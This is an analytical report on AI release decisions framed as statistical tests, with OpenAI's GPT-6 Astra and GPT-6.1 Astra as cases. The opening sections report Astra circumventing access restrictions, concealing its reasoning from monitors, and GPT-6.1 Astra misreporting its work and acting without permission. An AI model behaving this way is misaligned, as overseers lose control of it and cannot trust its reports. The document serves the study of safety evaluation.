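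Other results fell in between. In a test with mostly low stakes, Astra tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, and an automated monitor for serious misbehaviour flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days with Astra. It found low rates of misbehaviour but considered this weak evidence either way, partly because the model often recognised that it was in a test.

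One important result was worse for Astra than for its predecessor. Models like Astra reason in writing before they act, and OpenAI's monitors check this reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, and Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote there when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. The company decided to release Astra anyway because its other tests showed that the model was more likely to respect restrictions. It said there was a limit to how much further decline it would accept, but did not specify it.

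OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The general version had the full safeguards. The company limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and planned to widen access to vetted defenders later.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would hold the model back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behaviour.

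The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That ability and the tendency to act without permission are probably related, since a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful if the obstacle is a software bug and more dangerous if it is an access restriction.

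OpenAI has given no test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell or whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. It is also unclear how much the comparison with GPT-6 Astra counted. If the rule is that a new model must be at least as well behaved as the last one, the standard depends on which model came before. GPT-6.1 Astra might have behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on general release, and still have failed. OpenAI does not treat every decline as decisive, because it released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline in how well monitors could follow its reasoning.

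### Go, consider and stop

The two cases fit the categories used in drug trials reasonably well.

| Date (2026) | Question | Finding | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Is Astra Critical in cybersecurity? | OpenAI cannot rule it out | Consider: pause some work, add protections, keep testing | Judgement |
| 1 September | The same | Yes | No release without stronger safeguards | Judgement, from test scores and expert trials |
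| 1 September | Are the cybersecurity safeguards sufficient? | Yes | Go, with limits on advanced cybersecurity uses | Judgement |
| 3 September | Is Astra High in biology? | Above three of four thresholds | Keep High safeguards | Numerical thresholds, then judgement |
| 3 September | Is Astra Critical in biology? | Below all four thresholds | No additional safeguards | Numerical thresholds, then judgement |
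| 28 September | Is GPT-6.1 Astra well enough behaved? | No | Stop | Judgement |

News reports differ on whether the last decision was a stop or a delay. Beaumont writes that OpenAI was delaying the release, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company had chosen not to release the model. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI planned to focus on making future models safer, which amounts to stopping this version but not the line of models.

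The consider stage also works differently. A drug company that gets an inconclusive result collects more data on the same compound. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI gathered more evidence about Astra's abilities while also strengthening its safeguards. This is an advantage because a developer can fix a problem that a drug company could only measure. But if a developer keeps changing and retesting a model until it passes, the chance of a false go grows with each test. With a 5% chance of wrongly passing each time, a model whose fixes achieve nothing has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

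None of the numerical thresholds changed the outcome. OpenAI had already treated earlier models as High in biology, and GPT-6.1 Astra's scores did not change that classification. No published threshold determined whether Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, whether its safeguards were sufficient or whether it behaved well enough. For example, there was no minimum for its 91.5% refusal rate. On the same jailbreak test, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% and GPT-6 Luna 87.5%, and OpenAI released both. Those models are less capable at cyberattacks, so a lower rate may well be acceptable for them, but OpenAI has not said what rate a Critical model would need.

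## Writing the decision rule for an AI release

OpenAI released Astra with a refusal rate of 91.5% on its jailbreak test but published no minimum, so outsiders cannot tell what score would have blocked the release. A developer can set such a minimum before testing begins, following much the same steps as a drug company. The developer names the harm, sets the highest rate of harm it would accept, decides whether to presume the model safe or dangerous, and fixes the chance of each wrong decision.

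Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and safeguards meant to block it. Evaluators repeatedly try to get seriously harmful help from the model, and each success counts as a failure of the safeguards. The developer sets a harm limit of 1%, which is the highest failure rate it would accept for a release, and a target of 0.2%, which is the rate it hopes to achieve.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

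A threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). "Seriously harmful help" is too vague to meet this standard. A usable definition would specify what the help consists of (for example, correct instructions for a particular step in making a weapon), how much skill the person asking has, and who judges the answer.

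The decision rule must also specify what evaluators count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Of the 328 prompts Anthropic tested, four (1.2%) produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. With a limit of 1%, the model would fail if evaluators counted prompts but could pass if they counted responses.

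### From acceptable harm to a failure rate

A 1% failure rate does not measure harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which developers already use, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

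An AI developer would need a chain of estimates to convert a risk threshold into a limit on the failure rate. Suppose hostile users make 1,000 serious attempts a year, and one in every 10,000 successful attempts leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. With a failure rate of 1%, ten attempts succeed and the chance of an attack is about one in 1,000 per year. If that is the highest risk the developer can accept, the limit should be 1%. If hostile users make 10,000 attempts a year, the limit has to be 0.1%.

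Nobody knows these inputs well. Koessler and her co-authors point to the shortage of past incidents and the difficulty of estimating rare, severe events. They also warn that a company whose release depends on a risk estimate has an incentive to produce a low one. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

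*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would make the risk figure more binding. Its example of a tolerance is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer turns the tolerance into paired thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards must work at that level of ability. If the developer can't meet the safeguard threshold, it suspends development until it can. The 1% limit in the example is a safeguard threshold, and it would have to fall to 0.1% if a more capable model made each successful attempt ten times as likely to end in an attack.

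A developer can follow both proposals when it decides whether to release a model. The estimate of attacks per year may be too rough to serve as a strict rule, but evaluators can measure a failure rate. The developer can therefore commit to a limit on that rate and revise the reasoning behind the limit as evidence improves.

Few developers have stated how much harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies, and every company got less than 25% of the available marks for defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The scores cover only the text of the policies, so a company may have a clearer standard internally.

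### Presuming the model unsafe

Suppose the developer can run 300 independent attempts. If it presumes the model safe, its null hypothesis is that the failure rate is no higher than 0.2%. A model at that rate fails two or more times in 12% of such tests and three or more times in about 2%. To keep false alarms below the customary 5%, the developer flags the model only if it fails three or more times. But a model at the 1% limit has a 42% chance of failing two or fewer times, in which case the developer would release it.

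If the developer presumes the model unsafe, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is 1% or higher. The developer can reject it at the 5% level only if the model has no failures in 300 attempts, which a model with a 1% failure rate would achieve with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Kaur gives 299 as the smallest number of attempts without a failure that meets the 5% standard. The rule works like a non-inferiority test, with the harm limit as the margin. It cuts the false-go rate from 42% to 5%, but 45% of the time, a model that meets the target fails at least once and the developer withholds it.

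Allowing one failure in 300 attempts would reduce the false stops to 12% but raise the false gos to 20%. To reduce both, the developer needs more data. With 1,000 attempts and up to four failures allowed, it would release a model at the limit 2.9% of the time and withhold one at the target 5.2% of the time.

| True failure rate | Released: 300 attempts, two or fewer failures | Released: 300 attempts, no failures | Released: 1,000 attempts, four or fewer failures |
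|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 74.1% | 99.6% |
| 0.2% (target) | 97.7% | 54.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.5% | 80.9% | 22.2% | 44.0% |
| 1% (harm limit) | 42.2% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 6.0% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Even with 1,000 attempts, a model at 0.5%, half the limit, is more likely than not to be held back. A developer that wants a good chance of release therefore needs safeguards considerably better than the limit requires.

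The same rule can be written as an upper bound. One failure in 300 attempts is an observed rate of 0.33%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.6%, so the developer cannot rule out a true rate of 1%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) uses this form on a small scale to check an AI evaluation method for false detections. There were none in 20 cases, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. The method passed because this was below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, but it would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

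Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar procedure for regulators. A public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the conditions of use, and engineers then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with that probability. This separates the judgement about acceptable harm from the measurement. However, the statistical tools they recommend measure how often a system fails when its inputs change at random, not when someone deliberately attacks it. Testing for misuse requires attempts by people or programs trying to defeat the safeguards.

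### How confident the developer should be

The 5% false-go rate is a convention, and it may be too high given the harm each mistake could do. The cost formula for drugs also applies here, with p as the probability that the model is safe. If a false go is 999 times as bad as a false stop, the developer should release the model only when p is above 999/(999 + 1), or 99.9%. Kaur derives the equivalent rule for AI evaluations. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds that the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. It would want at least 915 attempts without a failure before accepting the lower rate.

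As with drugs, confidence after the test also depends on how likely the model was to be safe beforehand. Suppose for simplicity that the true failure rate is either 1% or 0.2%. After k failures in n attempts:

Odds of 1% after the test = odds before × (0.01/0.002)ᵏ × (0.99/0.998)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

| Result | Chance that the rate is 1%, if both rates were equally likely beforehand | Chance that the rate is 1%, if 0.2% was 90% likely beforehand |
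|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| No failures in 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| One failure in 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| Two failures in 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| Four failures in 1,000 | 17% | 2.2% |

The earlier rule allows release after four failures in 1,000 attempts. If the model was equally likely beforehand to be at the target or at the limit, that result leaves a 17% chance that it is at the limit. If releasing a model at the limit is considered 999 times as bad as withholding one at the target, the developer should release only after 1,000 attempts with no failures, and a model at the target would fail at least once in 86% of such tests. A developer that already had good reason to think the model safe could allow up to two failures, and would then withhold 32% of models at the target.

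These figures assume that the test represents real use. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate for a different set unless something links the two sets. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of passing no matter how many attempts evaluators make, perhaps because they never think of the right kind of attack. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, no number of clean results could reduce the chance that it is dangerous below about 1%, ten times what the cost ratio allows. Beyond a certain point, the developer gains more from a different kind of test than from more attempts of the same kind.

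### Losses that are hard to price

The ratio of 999 is only an illustration, and a developer's real estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A ratio of 10 requires 91% confidence, while a ratio of 10,000 requires 99.99%. The required confidence depends on the average loss, not the most likely one. If there is a 99% chance that a false go is 10 times as bad as a false stop, and a 1% chance that it is 100,000 times as bad, the average ratio is about 1,010, almost entirely because of the unlikely case, and the developer needs 99.9% confidence.

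The formula stops being useful if the possible loss has no upper bound. The developer would then need certainty before releasing a model, and since no test provides it, could never release anything. If withholding the model could also contribute to an unbounded loss, for instance by leaving defenders without it before a major attack, the formula gives no answer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. They mention an alternative from climate planning, choosing a decision that works reasonably well across many possible futures, but note that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

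Some regulators cap the probability of the worst outcomes directly and weigh costs only below the cap. The cap can be much stricter for greater harms. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and one in ten million for an accident that kills 100. The limit is therefore 100 times stricter for ten times the deaths. But existing limits don't provide a single figure to borrow for AI, because the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

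Who bears the loss also matters. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part and may benefit from the drug, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Suppose a false go causes 999 times as much loss to society as a false stop, but the company bears only a hundredth of the loss from a false go and all of the loss from a false stop. For the company, the ratio is then about 10, so it would release the model at 91% confidence instead of 99.9%. A harm limit should therefore count losses to outsiders in full.

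### What it costs to withhold a model

Withholding a model also harms people, although they are harder to identify. A model that could help someone make a pathogen may also help researchers develop a treatment, and one that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. If the developer had assigned a weight of 1 to a false stop and then raised it to 10 to account for delayed defensive work, the ratio would drop from 999 to about 100, and the required confidence that the model is safe would drop from 99.9% to 99.0%. The acceptable chance that the model is dangerous would therefore rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

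Lost benefits are difficult to measure. Maritime regulators have looked at aviation to estimate how much benefit should accompany a given risk of death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance. A developer could use revenue as a rough measure for a coding assistant, but revenue would probably understate the value of a model used mainly for basic research.

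A month's delay to improve safeguards is a much smaller loss than permanent withdrawal, so a developer that can retest soon should use the loss from a month's delay in the formula. This makes the threshold for releasing today higher than the threshold for releasing at all.

Developers may also argue that withholding a model achieves little when a competitor already offers a similar one. This is partly right, because only the additional harm counts against a release. But the additional benefit is also smaller, and the comparison changes with every new model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each company measures its risk against the latest competing model, the total risk can keep rising unnoticed. A fixed limit on the absolute failure rate avoids this, though it may sometimes hold back a model that would have made little difference.

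### Safety margins

Because a confidence bound allows only for chance, the EU's Code of Practice adds a safety margin for other sources of error. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what the model can do, and may proceed only if they determine that the risk is acceptable with a margin included. The margin has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

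- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because evaluators did not draw out the model's full ability.
- The safeguards may not hold, because people get around them or switch them off.

Under the Code, the company sets the size of the margin and must explain it in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for release would no longer hold.

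In the example, suppose the developer thinks real attackers may succeed twice as often as its evaluators. To keep the real rate below 1%, it must show that the measured rate is below 0.5%. Zero failures in 300 attempts would no longer be enough. With 1,000 attempts, it could allow one failure instead of four, and it would withhold a model with a measured rate of 0.2% in 59% of cases, up from 5%. Bringing both error rates back to about 5% would take roughly 4,100 attempts. Because a margin requires so many more attempts, the developer has a reason to improve the test so that it can justify a smaller one.

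Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often fail to include safety margins when they apply their capability thresholds, though they do not say how many companies this applies to. OpenAI appears to have compared Astra's 78% debugging score with an indicative threshold without allowing for error, which is consistent with this pattern. A company can compensate by treating a model as dangerous when its result is close to the threshold, as OpenAI did in biology, but unless it states the margin in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether it will do the same next time.

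Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin where the harm would be more serious or harder to reverse. By that reasoning, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs a larger margin than one that keeps the model on its own computers. The margin has to cover every later improvement in attack methods, since the developer cannot strengthen the safeguards on copies it no longer controls.

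### Using the consider zone for restricted release

An AI developer with an inconclusive result can gather more data, as a drug company would, and meanwhile release the model to a limited group. Many industries use two risk thresholds, which leave a similar middle range. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper threshold. If the risk is between the two, the activity may proceed provided the operator reduces the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

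The developer in the example could write this rule before testing starts:

| Point in testing | Failures so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| After 300 attempts | Three or more | Stop: no release until the developer has strengthened the safeguards and tested them afresh |
| After 300 attempts | Two or fewer | Consider: release to vetted users only, and continue to 1,000 attempts |
| After 1,000 attempts | Five or more | Stop: no wider release, and a review of the vetted users' access |
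| After 1,000 attempts | Four or fewer | Go: general release |

A model at the 1% limit reaches general release 2.7% of the time, and a model at the target fails to reach it 6.5% of the time. Allowing general release after a clean first 300 would raise the chance of releasing a model at the limit to 6.8%, above the intended 5%, because a dangerous model would then have two ways to pass.

A model with a failure rate at the 1% limit has a 42% chance of being released to vetted users. The same figure made the presumption of safety look weak, and it is tolerable here only if restricted access greatly reduces the number of hostile attempts. If vetted users make a fifth as many hostile attempts as the public would, a model with a 5% failure rate causes about as much harm in restricted release as a model with a 1% rate would in general release. The limit for restricted release could then be 5%,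 and a model at that limit would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of producing two or fewer failures in 300 attempts. This calculation no longer holds if vetting is poor or a vetted user leaks access.

The EU's Code lists access for vetted users, followed by gradual expansion, among its examples of safety measures, but it still requires the risk of a restricted release to be acceptable. The developer has to judge the restricted release by its own limit, and should not label a failed model "consider" just because it would still like to use it.

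Kaur asks developers to register their decision criteria before they decide on deployment, so that they cannot reinterpret the result afterwards. For a rule like this one, the record would include the definition of a failure, the limit and target, the size of the margin, the number of attempts and the conditions for vetted access. If the developer later raised the permitted number of failures from four to five, anyone could calculate that the chance of releasing a model at the limit after 1,000 attempts had risen from 2.9% to 6.6%.

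## How many tests a release decision needs

The 1% limit in the last example applied to hostile attempts, and there might be 1,000 of those a year. Other failures can happen in ordinary use, such as when a model working as an agent deletes files the user wanted to keep. A popular model handles billions of ordinary requests. If a developer runs 3,000 independent trials without a failure, then by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 0.1%. Over a billion comparable requests, that would be a million failures.

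Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Even a model at that rate would produce about one harmful output a day if it received a million queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out. In general, a developer that wants 95% confidence that N requests will lead to no more than F failures on average needs:

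Clean trials = 3 × N / F

To keep the average at one failure, the developer would have to run at least three times as many trials as the model will ever receive requests. Even a model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit would fail at least once in 26% of such tests, and the developer would then have to withhold it or test further.

### Trials that are not independent

Evaluators usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. If the model behaves safely in a scenario once, it will probably do so again, so the second run adds less information than a new scenario would. A standard formula converts the number of trials into the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

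Effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same scenario. ρ is 0 if results within a scenario are no more alike than results from different scenarios, and 1 if they are always the same. With 3,000 trials in 100 scenarios of 30 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000/15.5, or about 194. The upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%, above the 1% limit.

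A correlation of about 0.5 would arise if the model failed half the time in a few bad scenarios and never in the rest. Thirty runs would almost certainly expose a bad scenario, so a clean result shows that none of the 100 was bad. By the rule of three, bad scenarios could still make up 3% of all scenarios, and a model that fails half the time in 3% of them has a failure rate of 1.5%. (Other patterns with the same correlation give different bounds. If the scenarios' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common statistical model, the bound is about 0.75%.)

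Running each scenario 300 times instead of 30 would take 30,000 trials and raise the effective sample only from 194 to 199. Spreading the original 3,000 trials over 1,000 scenarios would raise the effective sample to 1,500 and lower the bound to 0.2%.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding failures that are rare within a scenario. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to several small models. Olmo-3-7B's single most likely answer was harmful for 0.3% of the queries, but over 10,000 attempts per query, it responded harmfully at least once to 17.9%. Small changes in wording also mattered. Rewording one query raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A test that uses only one wording of each request could easily miss such failures.

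*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual reference for handling such correlations when evaluators report a score. It uses clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them:

Standard error = (1/n) × √[ Σ (sum of score − average score, within a scenario)² ]

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating standard errors, reports that clustering them by scenario can make them more than three times as large as the ones evaluators typically publish. If the standard error is three times as large, the test contains a ninth as much information as it seems to. The same model's score can also differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

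This formula doesn't work when the tests find no failures, which is the case that matters most for a release. Every score then equals the average, so the standard error is zero however few scenarios the evaluators used. The data also contain no information about the correlation, so the developer has to take it from earlier models or similar tests, or make the most cautious assumption and count each scenario as one trial. With 100 scenarios and no failures, that assumption gives a bound of 3%.

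### Forecasting failures that did not occur

Since no developer can run billions of trials, researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful behaviour in response to each test query, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never occurred in the test. They then extrapolate from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

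The method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. It then fits a straight line through these points and extends it to forecast results for a larger number of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The forecast for that last query is a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answers.

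Jones and colleagues tried this on four Anthropic models, with queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, but a forecast that is far too low could lead to a false go.

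Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users make new kinds of request or when attackers learn from failed attempts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave the method a harder test with real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

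In their analysis, the forecast tends to be somewhat too high, which is the safer error, when the worst queries in use are of the same kind as those in the test. It can be far too low if a rare kind of query is missing from the test. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Extrapolating from the other prompts could not show how the model would respond to those attacks.

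Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, and they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

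A second approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At the same ratio, the three million trials needed for a one-in-a-million bound might fall to between 150,000 and 300,000, though nobody has shown that the reduction holds for failures that rare. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers could not use it.

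Like extrapolation, sampling from an unsafe version of the model can miss some kinds of failure. If the unsafe version seldom fails in some way that the original can, the estimate may become unstable or miss those failures, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and spends more of the budget on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. Both estimates cover only the queries that evaluators thought to include. A developer can reasonably use a high forecast as grounds for stopping, but a low one is much weaker grounds for release.

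### How large an uplift trial has to be

Counting failures shows how often a model gives harmful help, but not how much that help matters to the person who receives it. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people with and without access to the model. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = (z₁₋α + z_power)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

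Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and the two z values are the normal cut-offs for the chosen error rates. With a one-sided type I error rate of 5%, the formula gives these group sizes:

| Rise in success rate | 80% power | 90% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 62 | 86 | 109 |
| 5% to 15% | 109 | 150 | 190 |
| 5% to 10% | 341 | 472 | 596 |

A trial with 62 people per group would miss a real rise in novices' success rate from 20% to 40% one time in five. The developer would then conclude that a model that doubles novices' chance of success gives them no significant help. For a false-go rate of 5%, the developer needs 95% power, which requires about 109 people per group.

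Most uplift trials have been far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies with 15 teams, 30 experts and, in one laboratory trial, eight people. None of the three found clear evidence of uplift. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic's trial on acquiring biological weapons had groups of 8 to 10, and six other developers had no such trials on record. A trial with ten people per group and a pass-or-fail outcome has only about a 26% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 40%.

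The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how easily a developer can overinterpret a trial of this size. Twenty novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using a new model called Beam and ten using an existing one, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. With one Beam user in ten scoring above zero, the true share of novices who would do so using Beam could be as high as 39%. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much either model added to what novices could do on their own.

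### The biology trials of 2025 and 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each participant was in.

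The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant uplift, but it could not rule out that the models more than doubled the chance of success.

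Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which required about 75 people per group for 90% power. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40% after learning only that the result was not significant.

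The same result is more reassuring in percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 points, so the trial excludes a rise of 15 points in the share of novices who complete the core tasks. The models would therefore meet a harm limit of 15 points, but not one that forbids a doubling of the success rate. The ratio is arguably the better measure when the danger depends on how many people succeed, because doubling even a low success rate doubles the number of successes if the same number of people try.

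Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

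A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect, but on tasks done at a computer. It gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. But only ten people answered the written questions, switching between working with and without AI, while the other 47 typically did one programming task each. The many written answers are therefore better evidence about those ten people than about novices in general. Some participants also had experience prompting AI models.

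The two trials do not contradict each other, since answering a question about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from a lack of manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right DNA fragments, but only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Bad advice from the models was often the reason the others did not. Of the 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right fragments and method, a 41% success rate would have meant about 25 successes instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may have been more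 capable to begin with. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

A trial result can be out of date before a developer can use it. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Developers usually have only days or weeks between the end of training and a planned release. The co-author suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still reliable. The proposal applies only where the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which excludes models with published weights.

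### Combining several tests

A release decision normally depends on more than one test, so the developer has to decide beforehand how to combine the results. The simplest strict rule is to release the model only if it passes every test. Suppose each test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 5% of the time, and that the errors are independent.

| Number of tests | Safe model withheld | Dangerous model released, if every test looks for its danger | Dangerous model released, if only one test looks for its danger |
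|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | under 0.001% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | under 0.001% | 3.2% |

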